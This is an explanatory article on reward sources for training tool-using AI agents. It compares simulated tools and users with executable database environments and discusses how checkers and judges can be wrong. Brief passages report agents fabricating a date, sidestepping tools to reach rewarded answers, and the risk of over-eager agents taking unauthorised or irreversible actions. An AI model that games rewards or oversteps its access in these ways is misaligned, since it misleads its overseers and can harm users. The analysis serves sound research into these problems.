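# Simulated tools and users versus executable environments as reward sources for training AI agents

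## What is simulated in an agent's training, and what is executed?

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task over several steps, calling tools and writing messages. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a flight search, a calendar or a shop's order system. The agent calls it by writing the function's name and arguments, and gets text back. Developers now teach much of this skill by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a scorer grades each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This training takes place in an environment. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses that word for everything outside the agent, including the users, the tools and the verifiers that grade it.

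Some environments contain working software, so when the agent cancels an order, a program looks the order up in a database and changes its status. In other environments, a second language model writes the reply that such a program might have given, without running a program or consulting a database. A language model usually plays the customer as well. The agent receives text in both cases, and that text affects its grade and therefore what it learns.

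Agents can seldom practice on live services. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many services offer no public interface for programs, while training needs thousands of fast and stable interactions. Hand-built environments are scarce, and the two benchmarks the paper gives as examples contain three and five of them. Developers therefore use language models in one of two roles, which the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. The model can write the environment's code, which a computer then runs, or it can produce each of the environment's replies itself.

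### The training loop

A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at one task. At each step, the agent reads the transcript so far and produces an action, which is either a tool call or a message to the user. The environment then returns an observation, the text that the tool or the user sends back. The environment state is the set of stored facts that tool calls read and change, such as the rows of a database. Because the agent sees only the observations and not the whole state, researchers describe the loop as a *partially observable* Markov decision process.

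Wang and colleagues write an environment as a set of possible states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a reward function for each task, and a transition function

$$T(s_t, a_t) = (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}),$$

which takes the current state and the agent's action and yields the next state and an observation. In their system the database holds $s$, and the Python code behind the tools computes $T$. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, reduce the idea further and treat every tool call as a read or a write on a database. A read returns facts and leaves the state alone. A write changes it, and every later read should show the change.

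A language model in the place of the tool does something different. In the system of Tang and colleagues the simulator draws its reply from

$$e_t \sim P_\Phi(\cdot \mid \tau, \Omega),$$

where $\Phi$ is the simulating model, $\tau$ the transcript so far and $\Omega$ a prompt that holds the tool descriptions and the user's goal. The formula has no slot for a stored state that each call updates. If the agent cancelled something four calls ago, that fact exists only as a line in the transcript, and the model has to work it out again each time it writes a reply.

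When the rollout ends, the scorer assigns a reward $r$. The general theory allows a reward at every step, but Tang and colleagues use only the final one, so training aims to maximise the average reward over rollouts, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[r_\tau]$, where $\theta$ is the agent's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is its behaviour under them. Training raises this average in small steps. For each action, it computes the change in the weights that would make the action more probable, then multiplies that change by the action's *advantage*, which measures how much better than expected the outcome was. The action therefore becomes more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

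Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, runs the model several times on the same task. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Two properties of GRPO matter for simulated environments. It compares rewards only within a group of rollouts, so the agent learns nothing from a task if every rollout earns the same reward. It also assigns the same value to every token in a completion, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so it reinforces a careless tool call in a successful rollout as much as the good calls around it.

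The training update excludes text that comes from the environment. In *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), an agent practises web search on documents that a language model makes up. The paper reports that training on these documents along with the agent's own text could make the process unstable, so they are masked and the update uses only the agent's tokens. The agent therefore does not learn to imitate the simulator, but the simulator's text still influences what the agent does next and can affect the reward.

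### Tools, user and scorer

An environment for a tool-using agent has up to three parts, and a designer can choose code or a language model for each.

The tools are either executed or simulated. An executed tool is a program that runs and keeps a real stored state. A simulated tool needs much less. Tang and colleagues used only the names, parameters and descriptions of functions from a collection of public web interfaces, so the functions never had to work. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) gives the simulating model the tool specifications along with the interaction history, the reply format and a reference trajectory, which is a worked example of the task. Some systems can either execute or simulate the same set of tools. *C-World* (2026) describes an environment builder that runs either on live services or on an engine that approximates them.

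Many tasks need no user, because the whole request arrives at the start. When the agent has to hold a conversation, a language model normally plays the user, working from a brief that the agent cannot see. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks around such a brief. One example begins with the user complaining that a checkout service is returning errors again. The brief contains the decisive facts that a new version has just gone live and that the machine ran out of memory, but the agent learns them only if it asks.

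The scorer is a checker, which is code that inspects the final state or answer, or a judge, which is a language model that reads the rollout and grades it. Sun and colleagues use a checker that counts the words the agent's answer shares with the known correct one. In Tang and colleagues' system, a judge reads the whole transcript and returns 1, 0 or −1. Wang and colleagues combine the two. Their code compares the database before and after the rollout, and a judge reads that comparison and the transcript, then decides. They also supply a version that uses only the code.

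The table gives one system for each of the main combinations. It includes tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It also includes a variant of tau-bench from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which replaces the simulated customer with people but keeps the same agent and reward.

| Tools | User | Scorer | System |
|---|---|---|---|
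| Executed | None | Judge, with database checks as evidence | Agent World Model, by Wang and colleagues |
| Executed | Language model | Checker | tau-bench |
| Executed | Person | Checker | tau-bench in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* |
| Simulated | None | Checker | ZeroSearch, by Sun and colleagues |
| Simulated | Language model | Judge | TRUSTEE, by Tang and colleagues |

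The choices in the grid are less independent than they look, because simulating the tools tends to require a language model as the scorer too. A simulated tool leaves no database for a checker to inspect. ZeroSearch can still use a checker because its tasks are questions with known answers, so the scorer can ignore the steps before the answer. The result of a task such as "cancel this order" is a changed record, and where no record exists, a language model judge has to decide from the transcript whether the change took place.

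Papers use "simulated" and "synthetic" inconsistently, so this section classifies environments by what computes the reply when an agent makes a call. Fang and colleagues call their environments "fully simulated", but the tools are Python functions that read and write a database, so the environments are executable. The "synthetic" environments of Wang and colleagues are also executable, because a language model wrote the code but the code runs like any other program. Tang and colleagues use "fully simulated" for TRUSTEE's environment, which is simulated throughout because a language model writes every reply.

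Researchers disagree about how much it matters that tools are simulated. *CM2* (2026), which itself trains on simulated tools, calls simulation by language models the "dominant paradigm" for avoiding the work of maintaining real interfaces. Wang and colleagues consider such simulation unreliable, because language models hallucinate changes of state, and expensive, because each step may need another model call. Tang and colleagues argue that a simulator's replies need only be reasonable and consistent, even if they don't match the real world. If an agent is learning to look up the weather in Seattle, they say, the true temperature matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and reads the reply correctly.

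The weather example is a favourable case for simulation because a forecast call only reads data, and nothing later in the task depends on Seattle's weather having matched the simulator's description. Consistency is easy when no call changes anything, but it becomes the hard part of the requirement once tools can write data.

### How tau-bench works

Yao and colleagues built tau-bench to measure agents, but others have since used its structure for training. Fang and colleagues, for instance, modelled their practice conversations on it. Tau-bench contains 165 tasks, 115 for a retail shop and 50 for an airline. Each task includes an instruction for the simulated user, a policy document for the agent, a set of tools for working with a database, and an annotated goal.

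The language model that plays the customer receives the instruction, and the agent never sees it. In one airline task, the customer has a user name and wants to change her most recent reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline does not allow the change, she wants to cancel and rebook. The model is also instructed to be concise. The simulated user reveals the details over the course of the conversation, in its own words.

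The agent's prompt contains the policy document. The airline's document gives the current time and a list of rules, including that a passenger cannot modify a basic economy ticket or cancel it more than 24 hours after booking. The agent also has tools for looking up a user's details and for booking, changing and cancelling reservations. These tools are ordinary code, so a lookup returns what is in the database and a cancellation changes the database.

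To handle the request, the agent has to find the reservation and check its fare class and booking time against the rules. If the ticket is basic economy and was booked two days ago, the rules quoted above forbid both changing and cancelling it, and the agent should leave the reservation as it is, even if the customer pleads. If the same ticket was booked three hours ago, the agent may cancel it and book another. The customer says the same thing in both cases, so the agent has to use the tools to look up the stored facts that distinguish them.

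Scoring starts when the conversation is over. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) restates the two conditions for success. The final database must be identical to the single correct outcome, which follows from an annotated sequence of required actions. The agent's messages must also contain every piece of information that the task asks for, and the checker tests this by looking for the annotated strings in the text. The reward is binary:

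$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{final database} = \text{goal database}] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{all required outputs appear}].$$

No language model takes part in this calculation. An agent that cancels the wrong reservation gets 0, however polite and persuasive it is. The steps the agent takes to reach the outcome do not count either. An agent that looks up ten records it did not need can still get 1, because reads do not change the database.

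This works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents in conversation with a simulated user, notes that the designers wrote every instruction so that the policy permits only one. The result therefore depends heavily on the simulated customer. If the language model playing the customer forgets the fallback or asks for a different date, the agent can serve it without error and still leave the database in the wrong state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* uses real people to test how closely such simulated customers resemble human ones. It also acknowledges that later audits found faults in some of tau-bench's tasks and rewards.

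tau-bench is thus a mixed design, with a simulated user, executed tools and a checker. It is easy to file it under "simulation" because a language model plays the customer, and just as easy to file it under "real environments" because the database is real. Its successor, tau2-bench, mixes the parts more closely. It adds 114 telecom tasks in which, as *MUA-RL* describes them, the user can call tools as well, as a caller to technical support might change a setting on a phone. There a simulated person acts on an executed state.

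### A cancelled order, executed and simulated

A smaller, invented example shows what changes when a language model simulates the tools. Dana Ruiz has a store balance of $10 and two orders at an online shop. Order 4471, a $40 desk lamp, is marked "processing", and order 4468, a kettle, is marked "shipped". She asks the agent to cancel the lamp. The shop cancels only orders that have not shipped, and it pays refunds into the store balance. Afterwards, the lamp order should be cancelled, the kettle order unchanged and the balance $50.

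An executed cancellation tool might look like this:

```python
def cancel_order(order_id):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    if order is None:
        return "Error: order not found"
    if order.status != "processing":
        return "Error: order status is " + order.status
    order.status = "cancelled"
    balance[order.customer] += order.price
    return "Order " + order_id + " cancelled and refunded"
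```

Now the agent swaps two digits and calls `cancel_order("4417")`. The program searches for a row with that number, finds none, returns "Error: order not found", and leaves the database unchanged. The agent can look up Dana's orders, notice the mistake and try again. If it does this in only some rollouts, training can use the real difference between them.

A simulated tool is a language model that generates the tool's output without looking up a record. Suppose Dana wants to cancel a lamp order, but the agent calls the cancellation function with the wrong order number. The model's input contains the request, a function with a fitting name, and a number of the right length, so "Order 4417 cancelled and refunded" is a highly plausible output. The model may instead return the correct error, particularly if its prompt lists Dana's orders and it compares the numbers, but this isn't guaranteed.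 If it returns the confirmation, the agent has no reason to check it, and the scorer determines whether the agent is rewarded even though the lamp is still on its way.

Execution guarantees that the tool's reply follows from the code and the stored rows, but the code can be wrong. If the programmer had left out the check on the order's status, the tool would cancel the order for the kettle even though it was in the delivery van. The error would at least be the same every time, and it would leave a trace in the database that a checker could find.

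Simulated tools go wrong in more varied ways, and three of them need names.

*State drift* is a growing gap between the state that the simulator's replies imply and the state that earlier actions should have produced. Suppose the agent cancels the right order, 4471, and then asks for Dana's balance. The simulated tool returns $10, the balance at the start of the conversation, when it should return $50. Dana wants to spend $30 of the refund on a new lamp, and the simulated payment tool declines for lack of funds. Each reply looks consistent with the one before it, but the implied state has moved further from the true one with each call, and there is no stored balance to correct it.

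*Inconsistency* is a contradiction within one simulated response or between two. A single reply might list order 4471 as "cancelled" and give its delivery date as Thursday. Or two consecutive lookups of the order might return "processing" and then "shipped". Lyu and colleagues worry most about contradictions between rollouts, since the agent attempts each task many times during training. If the same call in the same state succeeds in one rollout and fails in another, the action appears good in the first and bad in the second. The resulting updates can differ widely in size and even point in opposite directions, which makes training unstable.

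*Leniency* is the simulator's tendency to accept actions, or volunteer help, when the real tool or person would not. Examples include the invented success for order 4417 and a simulated tool that cancels the kettle order after the kettle has shipped. Simulated users can be lenient too. A real Dana would probably say "the lamp I bought last week" and leave the agent to find the order number, but a simulated Dana may give the number in her first message and add that the parcel has not left the warehouse. The agent then gets no practice in looking up either fact.

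The prompts given to simulators may encourage leniency. A real cancellation tool receives only an order number. The simulated tools of Tang and colleagues also receive the user's goal, and the simulated search engine of Sun and colleagues receives the question and its correct answer. This extra information helps the simulator write a relevant reply, but it also lets the simulator answer the call the agent should have made instead of the one it made.

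The three faults can occur separately, and fixing one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Lyu and colleagues address inconsistency by keeping a record, for each task, of earlier calls and replies, which the simulator consults before it answers. This stops a lookup from returning "processing" in one rollout and "shipped" in the next. But the record lists each call by its tool and arguments, so a lookup of order 4471 would still return "processing" after the cancellation, unless the model recognises that the state has changed. The record would also preserve lenient replies. Once the simulator has confirmed the cancellation of order 4417, every later rollout in which the agent makes the same mistake would get the same confirmation.

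## How does an executable environment produce a reward, and how can it be wrong?

An executable environment keeps its facts in a database, so a scorer can grade the agent on what it changed rather than what it claims to have done. The scorer needs the state of the database before and after the rollout. Agent World Model (Wang et al.) gives every rollout its own server and its own copy of the database, and runs 1,024 copies at once. The agent's calls change only its own copy, and the system restores the original after the rollout. Every attempt at a task therefore starts from the same facts, so differences in reward within a GRPO group should come from what the agent did.

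Write $\Delta$ for the set of differences between the two databases, $R$ for the changes that the task requires and $A$ for the changes that it allows. A full check is then

$$r = \mathbb{1}[R \subseteq \Delta] \times \mathbb{1}[\Delta \subseteq A].$$

The condition $R \subseteq \Delta$ tests whether the agent made every required change, and $\Delta \subseteq A$ tests whether it made only allowed changes. When Dana Ruiz wants to cancel her lamp, $R$ contains two changes: the lamp's status becomes "cancelled" and her balance rises from $10 to $50. If $A$ contains only those two changes, the check is as strict as tau-bench's, which requires the final database to be identical to the goal.

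Now suppose the shop's cancellation tool lacks its status check, and the agent cancels the kettle order along with the lamp order. A checker that reads only the lamp's row gives the full reward, but one that compares the whole database gives none, because the kettle order has changed and the balance is above $50.

Comparing the whole database with a goal state catches unforeseen side effects, but it works only if the task's author can list every acceptable outcome. If Dana asks for "any lamp under $40" and the shop sells six such lamps, comparing against a single goal database will reject five acceptable purchases. Tests that check only particular rows can accept all six lamps, but they miss any damage their author did not foresee.

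### Two environments built by hand

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) relies on human-written tests for particular tasks. As *ProST* (2025) describes it, AppWorld contains 750 tasks and simplified working versions of nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. The agent writes Python code that calls the applications' functions, reads the output or error message, and declares the task complete when it finishes. A set of assertions then checks the final database. The applications themselves have 1,780 separate tests.

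Two papers that train agents in AppWorld, *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), set the reward to the fraction of assertions that pass. In evaluation, both count a task as done only if all of them pass. The fraction helps GRPO on hard tasks. If four rollouts pass one, two, two and four of five assertions, an all-or-nothing reward gives each of them 0, so GRPO learns nothing from them, while the fraction ranks them with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. But the fraction also rewards the agent for assertions that were true before it acted. If one of the five checks that nothing else has changed, an agent that stops immediately gets 0.2.

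*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) saves a snapshot of the state at every turn, so it can grade the agent's intermediate steps as well as the final state. In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message from a phone whose cellular service is off. The sending tool returns a connection error, and the agent has to work out that it must turn the service on and try again. The scenario has four *milestones*: the setting changes, the agent looks up the contact, the agent calls the sending tool, and the message database contains the right text for the right number. The first two can happen in either order, but both must come before the sending. The scorer tries every way of matching milestones to turns that respects this order, rates each milestone's match from 0 to 1, and keeps the highest average.

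ToolSandbox also has *minefields*, which are events that must not happen. The score is

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{score}_{M-} = 0],$$

where $\text{score}_{M+}$ is the milestone average and $\text{score}_{M-}$ measures how closely the rollout matched a minefield, so hitting one wipes out all credit. In one test, the agent needs today's date but has no tool that supplies it. GPT-4 made up a date and passed it to a tool that computes the time between two dates, which was the minefield. Comparing databases would not have caught this, because computing a difference changes no stored fact.

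Grading the steps an agent takes requires a lot of human work and can penalize valid alternatives. Two experts wrote the 1,032 scenarios with their milestones and minefields. One drafted them, and the other tested them by playing the agent. An agent that got the right phone number without using the contact search would still miss a milestone.

### From a website's name to a reward

Writing tests by hand limits how many environments anyone can build, so Wang and colleagues have a language model, GPT-5, do all the work. They start from the names of 100 popular websites and have the model invent more services until they have 1,000 scenarios, such as a music service or a clinic's booking desk. A language model screens out scenarios that only offer things to read, and a similarity filter removes near-duplicates. GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each scenario, 10,000 in total. The tasks assume the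 user has already logged in, and each one states every detail the agent needs, so nobody has to play the user.

The tasks come before the software because they determine what it must contain. A task about cancelling an order needs a table of orders with a status column. GPT-5 designs the tables and columns of a SQLite database, then adds sample rows so that each task is possible from the start. For instance, a task about updating stock needs a product in stock. GPT-5 then specifies the tools and writes the Python code behind them. The average environment has 18.5 tables, 129 rows, 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code, and the full set of environments has 35,062 tools.

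In the last step, GPT-5 writes a verification function for each task. The function queries the initial and final databases and returns what it finds. One task in the Spotify environment is to add "Blinding Lights" to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The function for this task looks up the playlist in both databases, counts the tracks before and after, lists the new ones and reports whether the song is among them. An unwanted second song would show up in that list. But the function queries no other playlist, so if the agent deleted one, the report would not mention it. In the notation above, the function tests $R$ fully but tests $\Delta \subseteq A$ only for this playlist.

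| Stage | What GPT-5 writes | Cost per 100 samples | First-attempt success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A description of the service | $0.43 | – |
| Tasks | Ten requests per scenario | $0.56 | – |
| Database | Tables and columns | $3.59 | 88.3% |
| Sample data | The initial rows | $13.75 | 88.2% |
| Tool specification | Names, parameters and reply formats | $23.74 | – |
| Tool code | The Python program | $12.81 | 86.8% |
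| Verification | The before-and-after queries | $2.21 | – |
| Total | | $57.09 | |

If one sample is one environment, the model calls for all 1,000 cost less than $600. The code that the reward depends on accounts for 4% of that cost.

"Success" in the table means that the code ran. After each stage, the system runs the code GPT-5 wrote, returns any errors to the model and allows up to five rounds of correction. It tolerates failures in up to a tenth of the tables or rows, and it requires the finished server to start and list its tools. If an environment still fails after the last round, the system keeps the best attempt. A cancellation tool that failed to refund the customer would pass these tests.

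### Code that runs and is still wrong

Wang and colleagues had two language models look for bugs in 100 of the environments. GPT-5.1 found at least one in 74% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Many of these bugs may affect only a few tools or unusual inputs, but GPT-5.1 judged that they blocked 14% of the tasks, and Claude judged that they blocked 11.5%. People who inspected the bugs traced 44% to inputs that the code did not handle, such as a missing value. The prompt for the tool code may be part of the cause, since it forbids exception handlers and defensive programming.

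Under GRPO, a task that no agent can finish mostly wastes computing time, because its rollouts all earn about the same reward. But it also makes the results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that 24% to 28% of the training tasks were never solved, depending on the size of the agent, and they take this as evidence that the tasks are difficult. More than a tenth of the tasks in the sample were blocked, so some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible.

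Bugs that affect only some rollouts do more damage. About 4% of training rollouts hit an environment error, mostly internal errors triggered by particular agent actions. Such a rollout earns 0, just as if the agent had failed. If other attempts at the task succeed, the update makes the calls before the crash less likely, even if they were all correct.

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* handles AppWorld server failures differently, by restarting the server and rerunning the episode, for up to five attempts. This fixes a timeout, but not a bug that the same call triggers each time. Hand-built environments also need checking for faults. The same paper excludes two of AppWorld's 57 development tasks because their definitions contain bugs, and *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) observes that longer episodes have more ways to end in a fault instead of a verdict.

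Other teams generate environments from richer starting material and test them more thoroughly. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model search the web for real services' documentation before it writes any code. A second model then writes test cases, checks that each tool's results match the expected behaviour and that the database changes as it should, and sends faulty code back with a report. This would catch the missing refund if the second model had written a test for it.

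Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, go further and show that each environment can be solved. They start from programming exercises with known solutions and break each solution into tools. In one environment, the agent has to find the number closest to a target in a hidden sorted list, using a tool that reveals one element at a time. The known solution supplies the right answer for every test input. A language model then writes ten programs that attempt the task using only the tools, and they keep the environment if at least one program passes every test.

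CodeGym's guarantee covers a narrow kind of task. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the agent found the answer. Once they had enough information, some models that reason at length worked out the answer by reasoning instead of using the tools. To discourage this, Du and colleagues had to make the inputs harder.

AgentScaler, the system of Fang and colleagues, turns interface descriptions into code that reads and writes databases. It compares the final database with the goal state to select conversations for the agent to imitate, not to compute a reward. This comparison cannot verify tasks that only read data, because the database doesn't change and an agent that did nothing would also match the goal. For these tasks, AgentScaler keeps a conversation only if every call and argument matches a reference sequence. This filter discards some good examples,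 and the same rule used as a reward would penalize every valid solution except one. tau-bench instead searches the agent's messages for the facts the user asked for.

| System | Starting material | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | 1,000 environments, 35,062 tools |
| EnvScaler | Existing sets of tasks | 191 environments |
| EnvFactory | Documentation found online | 85 environments, 842 tools |
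| AgentScaler | Interface descriptions | Over 1,000 domains, over 30,000 tools |
| CodeGym | Programming exercises | Over 13,000 environments, over 80,000 task set-ups |

These sizes are not directly comparable, because an average CodeGym environment has six or seven tools and an Agent World Model environment has 35. Bug counts can also mislead. The two models that inspected Agent World Model also inspected EnvScaler, by Song and colleagues (2026). They found about two bugs per environment in EnvScaler and roughly three to four in Agent World Model, yet judged that EnvScaler's bugs blocked around half of its tasks. This comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who built Agent World Model, a rival to EnvScaler. They also report that DeepSeek generated thousands of executable environments for its V3.2 model but released neither the environments nor the pipeline, so outsiders cannot count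 the bugs.

### Checkers that fail good work and pass bad

Even when the tools work, the answer key can be wrong, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The other 24 have faults such as wrong passenger details in the key, vague instructions, or dates in the past that make the requested action impossible. Some keys contradict the airline's own policy, for example by including cancellations it forbids. An agent trained on such a task would earn 1 for breaking the policy and 0 for following it. Princeton's page refers to *SABER* (2025), by Cuadron and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also cite Cuadron's group for the verified edition of tau2-bench on which they test their agents.

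The faults push scores both up and down. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of tau-bench, repaired the tasks and the scoring separately to measure each repair's effect. Strong models scored much higher on the repaired tasks, because the faulty tasks had limited the score any agent could reach. But the original scoring rule had inflated some models' scores.

In other tasks, the answer key accepts only one of the reasonable answers. Tau2-bench's airline policy forbids changing the destination of a basic economy ticket, but does not say whether the agent may reach the same result by cancelling the ticket and booking another. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined the policy clause by clause and then ran three models four times on each task. In seven of the 50 airline tasks, the policy supported more than one outcome. In one of these, a clause offers a certificate as compensation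 "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. The models consistently read the change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld the certificate. All 12 runs failed because the key required it.

The three models succeeded in 37% of runs on those seven tasks and in 51% on the others. Part of the gap comes from the method, because Cao confirmed a loophole only on tasks where at least one run had failed. Difficulty alone also does not explain how the gap varied between models. The success rate of GPT-5, the strongest of the three, was 32 percentage points lower on the ambiguous tasks, while the other two models' rates were about 5 points lower.

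Cao found two ambiguous clauses in the retail domain, but they affected no tasks. The retail tools contain 32 policy checks that block forbidden actions however the agent interprets the text. The airline tools don't check whether a passenger qualifies for cancellation or compensation, so the agent's reading of the policy determines what happens to the database. Cao suggests that the airline's rules are too complicated to code easily, but two domains are too few to separate the effect of complicated rules from that of permissive tools.

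Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, has corrected many of these tasks. In its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, it credits outside audits, especially Amazon's tau2-Bench Verified, and contributions from Anthropic and others. By Cao's count, the new release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven with ambiguous policies. However, the release did not change the policy text. One corrected task now allows the agent to upgrade a basic economy ticket to change its flights, and another requires the agent to refuse, although both depend on the same clause. Cao argues that adding one sentence to the policy would have settled both.

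The problem also occurs outside customer service. In 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, and one agent's score rose by 12.1%. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) attributes 16 of the 28 to a mismatch between the instruction and the test. Maintainers can fix such a mismatch by adding the test's hidden requirement to the instruction, but this gives away part of the solution. They can instead loosen the test to accept any correct solution, which keeps the task as hard as its author intended. This takes more care, since a test that is too loose will accept wrong solutions.

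In training, a wrong verdict changes the agent instead of just distorting a benchmark score. Under GRPO, the size of that change depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in the group. Wang and colleagues use groups of 16 rollouts. If 15 fail on a hard task and the last is a *false success*, a rollout that earns reward although the task was not done, the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The false success then has an advantage of nearly 4, and the update strongly reinforces whatever the agent did. If 12 of the other 15 rollouts had truly succeeded, the false success would have an advantage of only about 0.5.

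The pattern reverses for a correct rollout that the checker rejects. Its advantage is about −1.7 if 12 others pass and about −0.3 if only one other does. A loose checker therefore does the most harm on hard tasks, while an overly strict one does the most harm on easy tasks.

### Who decides when the code may be wrong?

Wang and colleagues cite corrections to tau2-bench and other benchmarks as a reason not to rely on code alone for the reward. Their judge, GPT-5, receives the transcript, the verification function's output, and a description of what success and failure should look like in the database. They also tell the judge that the function's output may be empty or wrong. The judge returns one of four verdicts. "Completed" gives a reward of 1, "partially completed" gives 0.1, and "agent error" and "environment error" both give 0. Under separate rules, a malformed call by the agent ends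 the rollout with a reward of −1.

They describe three cases. In the first, the agent summarises the bids on an auction item, and the code and the judge agree. In the second, the agent tries to create a routine, but the environment misbehaves and the database looks the same before and after. Code that expects a change would report a failure, but the judge reads in the transcript that the request had succeeded without needing to change anything, and marks the task as completed. In the third, a tool error misleads the agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it. Every later call succeeds, so the transcript looks fine, but the verification function shows that the real event has not changed, and the judge rejects the rollout.

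The duplicate event is a strong argument against judging by transcript alone, but code would have rejected that rollout without a judge's help. The case for giving a judge the final word rests on the routine, and it is risky because a false success can also produce a convincing transcript and an unchanged database. The judge was right only if the routine was already in place, and a more careful verification function could have tested for that.

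Wang and colleagues compared the methods by training agents of three sizes with each kind of reward and testing them on three benchmarks. Agents trained with the combined method scored highest in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the ninth. On tau2-bench, for example, the middle-sized agent completed 33% of tasks after training with the combined method, 30% with code alone and 26% with a judge that saw only the transcript.

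Code alone beat transcripts alone in only three of the paper's nine comparisons, so its figures do not support, as a general rule, its claim that transcripts alone gave the weakest results and code alone improved on them. Using both kinds of evidence seems to work better than using either alone. Part of the combined version's advantage over code alone may also come from its 0.1 reward for partial completion, since the code-only version gave a reward of either 1 or 0.

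None of this measures how often the judge's verdicts are correct. Wang and colleagues tested consistency by having three models judge 100 rollouts five times each. GPT-5.1 contradicted its own majority verdict at least once on 9% of the rollouts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18%, and Qwen3.5, an open model, on 24%. A judge could be perfectly consistent and still make the same mistake every time. It could also plausibly share mistakes with the tasks, tools and verification code, because GPT-5 wrote them all and then judged the results.

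Pure code checks have the advantage of being repairable. They always give the same verdict on the same databases, so once an auditor finds a bad answer key, one correction fixes it for every later rollout. This favours code when the final state shows whether the agent succeeded and someone has tested the answer key. In Agent World Model, a language model wrote all 10,000 verification functions, and the inspected environments contain about three to four bugs each on average. A judge that can discount bad evidence is a reasonable safeguard there, and it costs only about $1.80 per training step.

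### What an executed copy leaves out

Running code makes an environment consistent, but not necessarily similar to the real service. When a company keeps its software closed, the builder has to guess how it works. For Agent World Model's version of Spotify, GPT-5 invented the tools, limits and error messages from little more than the name, so they can differ from the real ones in the same way every time. Xu and colleagues reduce the guesswork by starting from documentation. When Lu and colleagues cannot reasonably write a Python version of a tool, they connect it to a live web service, which gives real answers but leaves them without control over the service's state. Real services can also require accounts, and Wang and colleagues left out tasks that needed a login to GitHub or Notion when they tested their agents on real servers.

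The state cannot be reset after an action that cannot be undone, such as sending a real email or bank transfer, so the agent cannot try it 15 more times. In a copy, sending a message only adds a row to a table, and nobody reads the message. The agent can practise sending it to the right person, but not dealing with what happens after that person reads it. Agent World Model also leaves out permissions, because every task begins after login. Wang and colleagues warn that an over-eager agent could access data without authorisation or make irreversible changes, and they want developers to train such agents in access control before deploying them.

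A database of 129 rows cannot represent the open web. Agent World Model's screening step rejects news sites and other sites that people mainly read, and its tasks involve neither browsing nor searching for information. A builder could store a fixed collection of pages, but an agent researching a question may type any query, and the collection would have to contain something useful for it. A language model can write a plausible page for any query, which is why Sun and colleagues used one in place of a search engine.

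## How does a language model stand in for a tool, and who then gives the reward?

Two early systems used simulated tools to test agents, not to train them. One was ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023. It is a sandbox in which a language model writes the tools' replies, so researchers could look for risky behaviour without setting up the tools. *CM2* credits ToolEmu with showing that such sandboxes can reveal risky behaviour. A made-up reply does limited harm in such a test, because a researcher can reread any run that looks dangerous and discard it if no real tool would have replied that way. In training, however, every reward changes the agent, and usually nobody reads the rollout.

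The other system, StableToolBench, was built to keep an older benchmark usable. That benchmark, ToolBench, tested agents on a large collection of public APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 44.4% of calls to those APIs still succeeded. Disabling some of the working tools on purpose made the agents' scores fall sharply, so a change in the APIs could be mistaken for a change in the agents. The replacement server first searches a store of about 165,000 past calls. If it finds no match, it tries the live API, and if that fails too, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply from the API's documentation. The server then saves the reply, whether real or simulated, so later agents get the same answer to the same call even if GPT-4 Turbo invented it.

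Guo and colleagues also found a problem with ToolBench's judge, GPT-3.5. It graded both whether each task was solvable and whether the agent had solved it, and an unsolvable task counted as a pass. They tested two ways of prompting the same agent on the same 200 tasks. GPT-3.5 marked about 20 tasks per run as solved for each method, but the pass rates were 32% to 38% for the first and 47% to 55% for the second. Most of the difference came from the judge labeling more tasks unsolvable when it graded the second method. Guo and colleagues switched to a stronger judge and a fixed list of solvable tasks. These models are now long outdated, but training systems still combine a simulator with a judge.

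### What the simulator reads and writes

When the agent calls a simulated tool, a program puts the call and the tool's description into a prompt for a language model. The model writes a reply, often in the structured text format JSON, and the program passes that reply to the agent as the observation. Systems differ mainly in what else the prompt contains.

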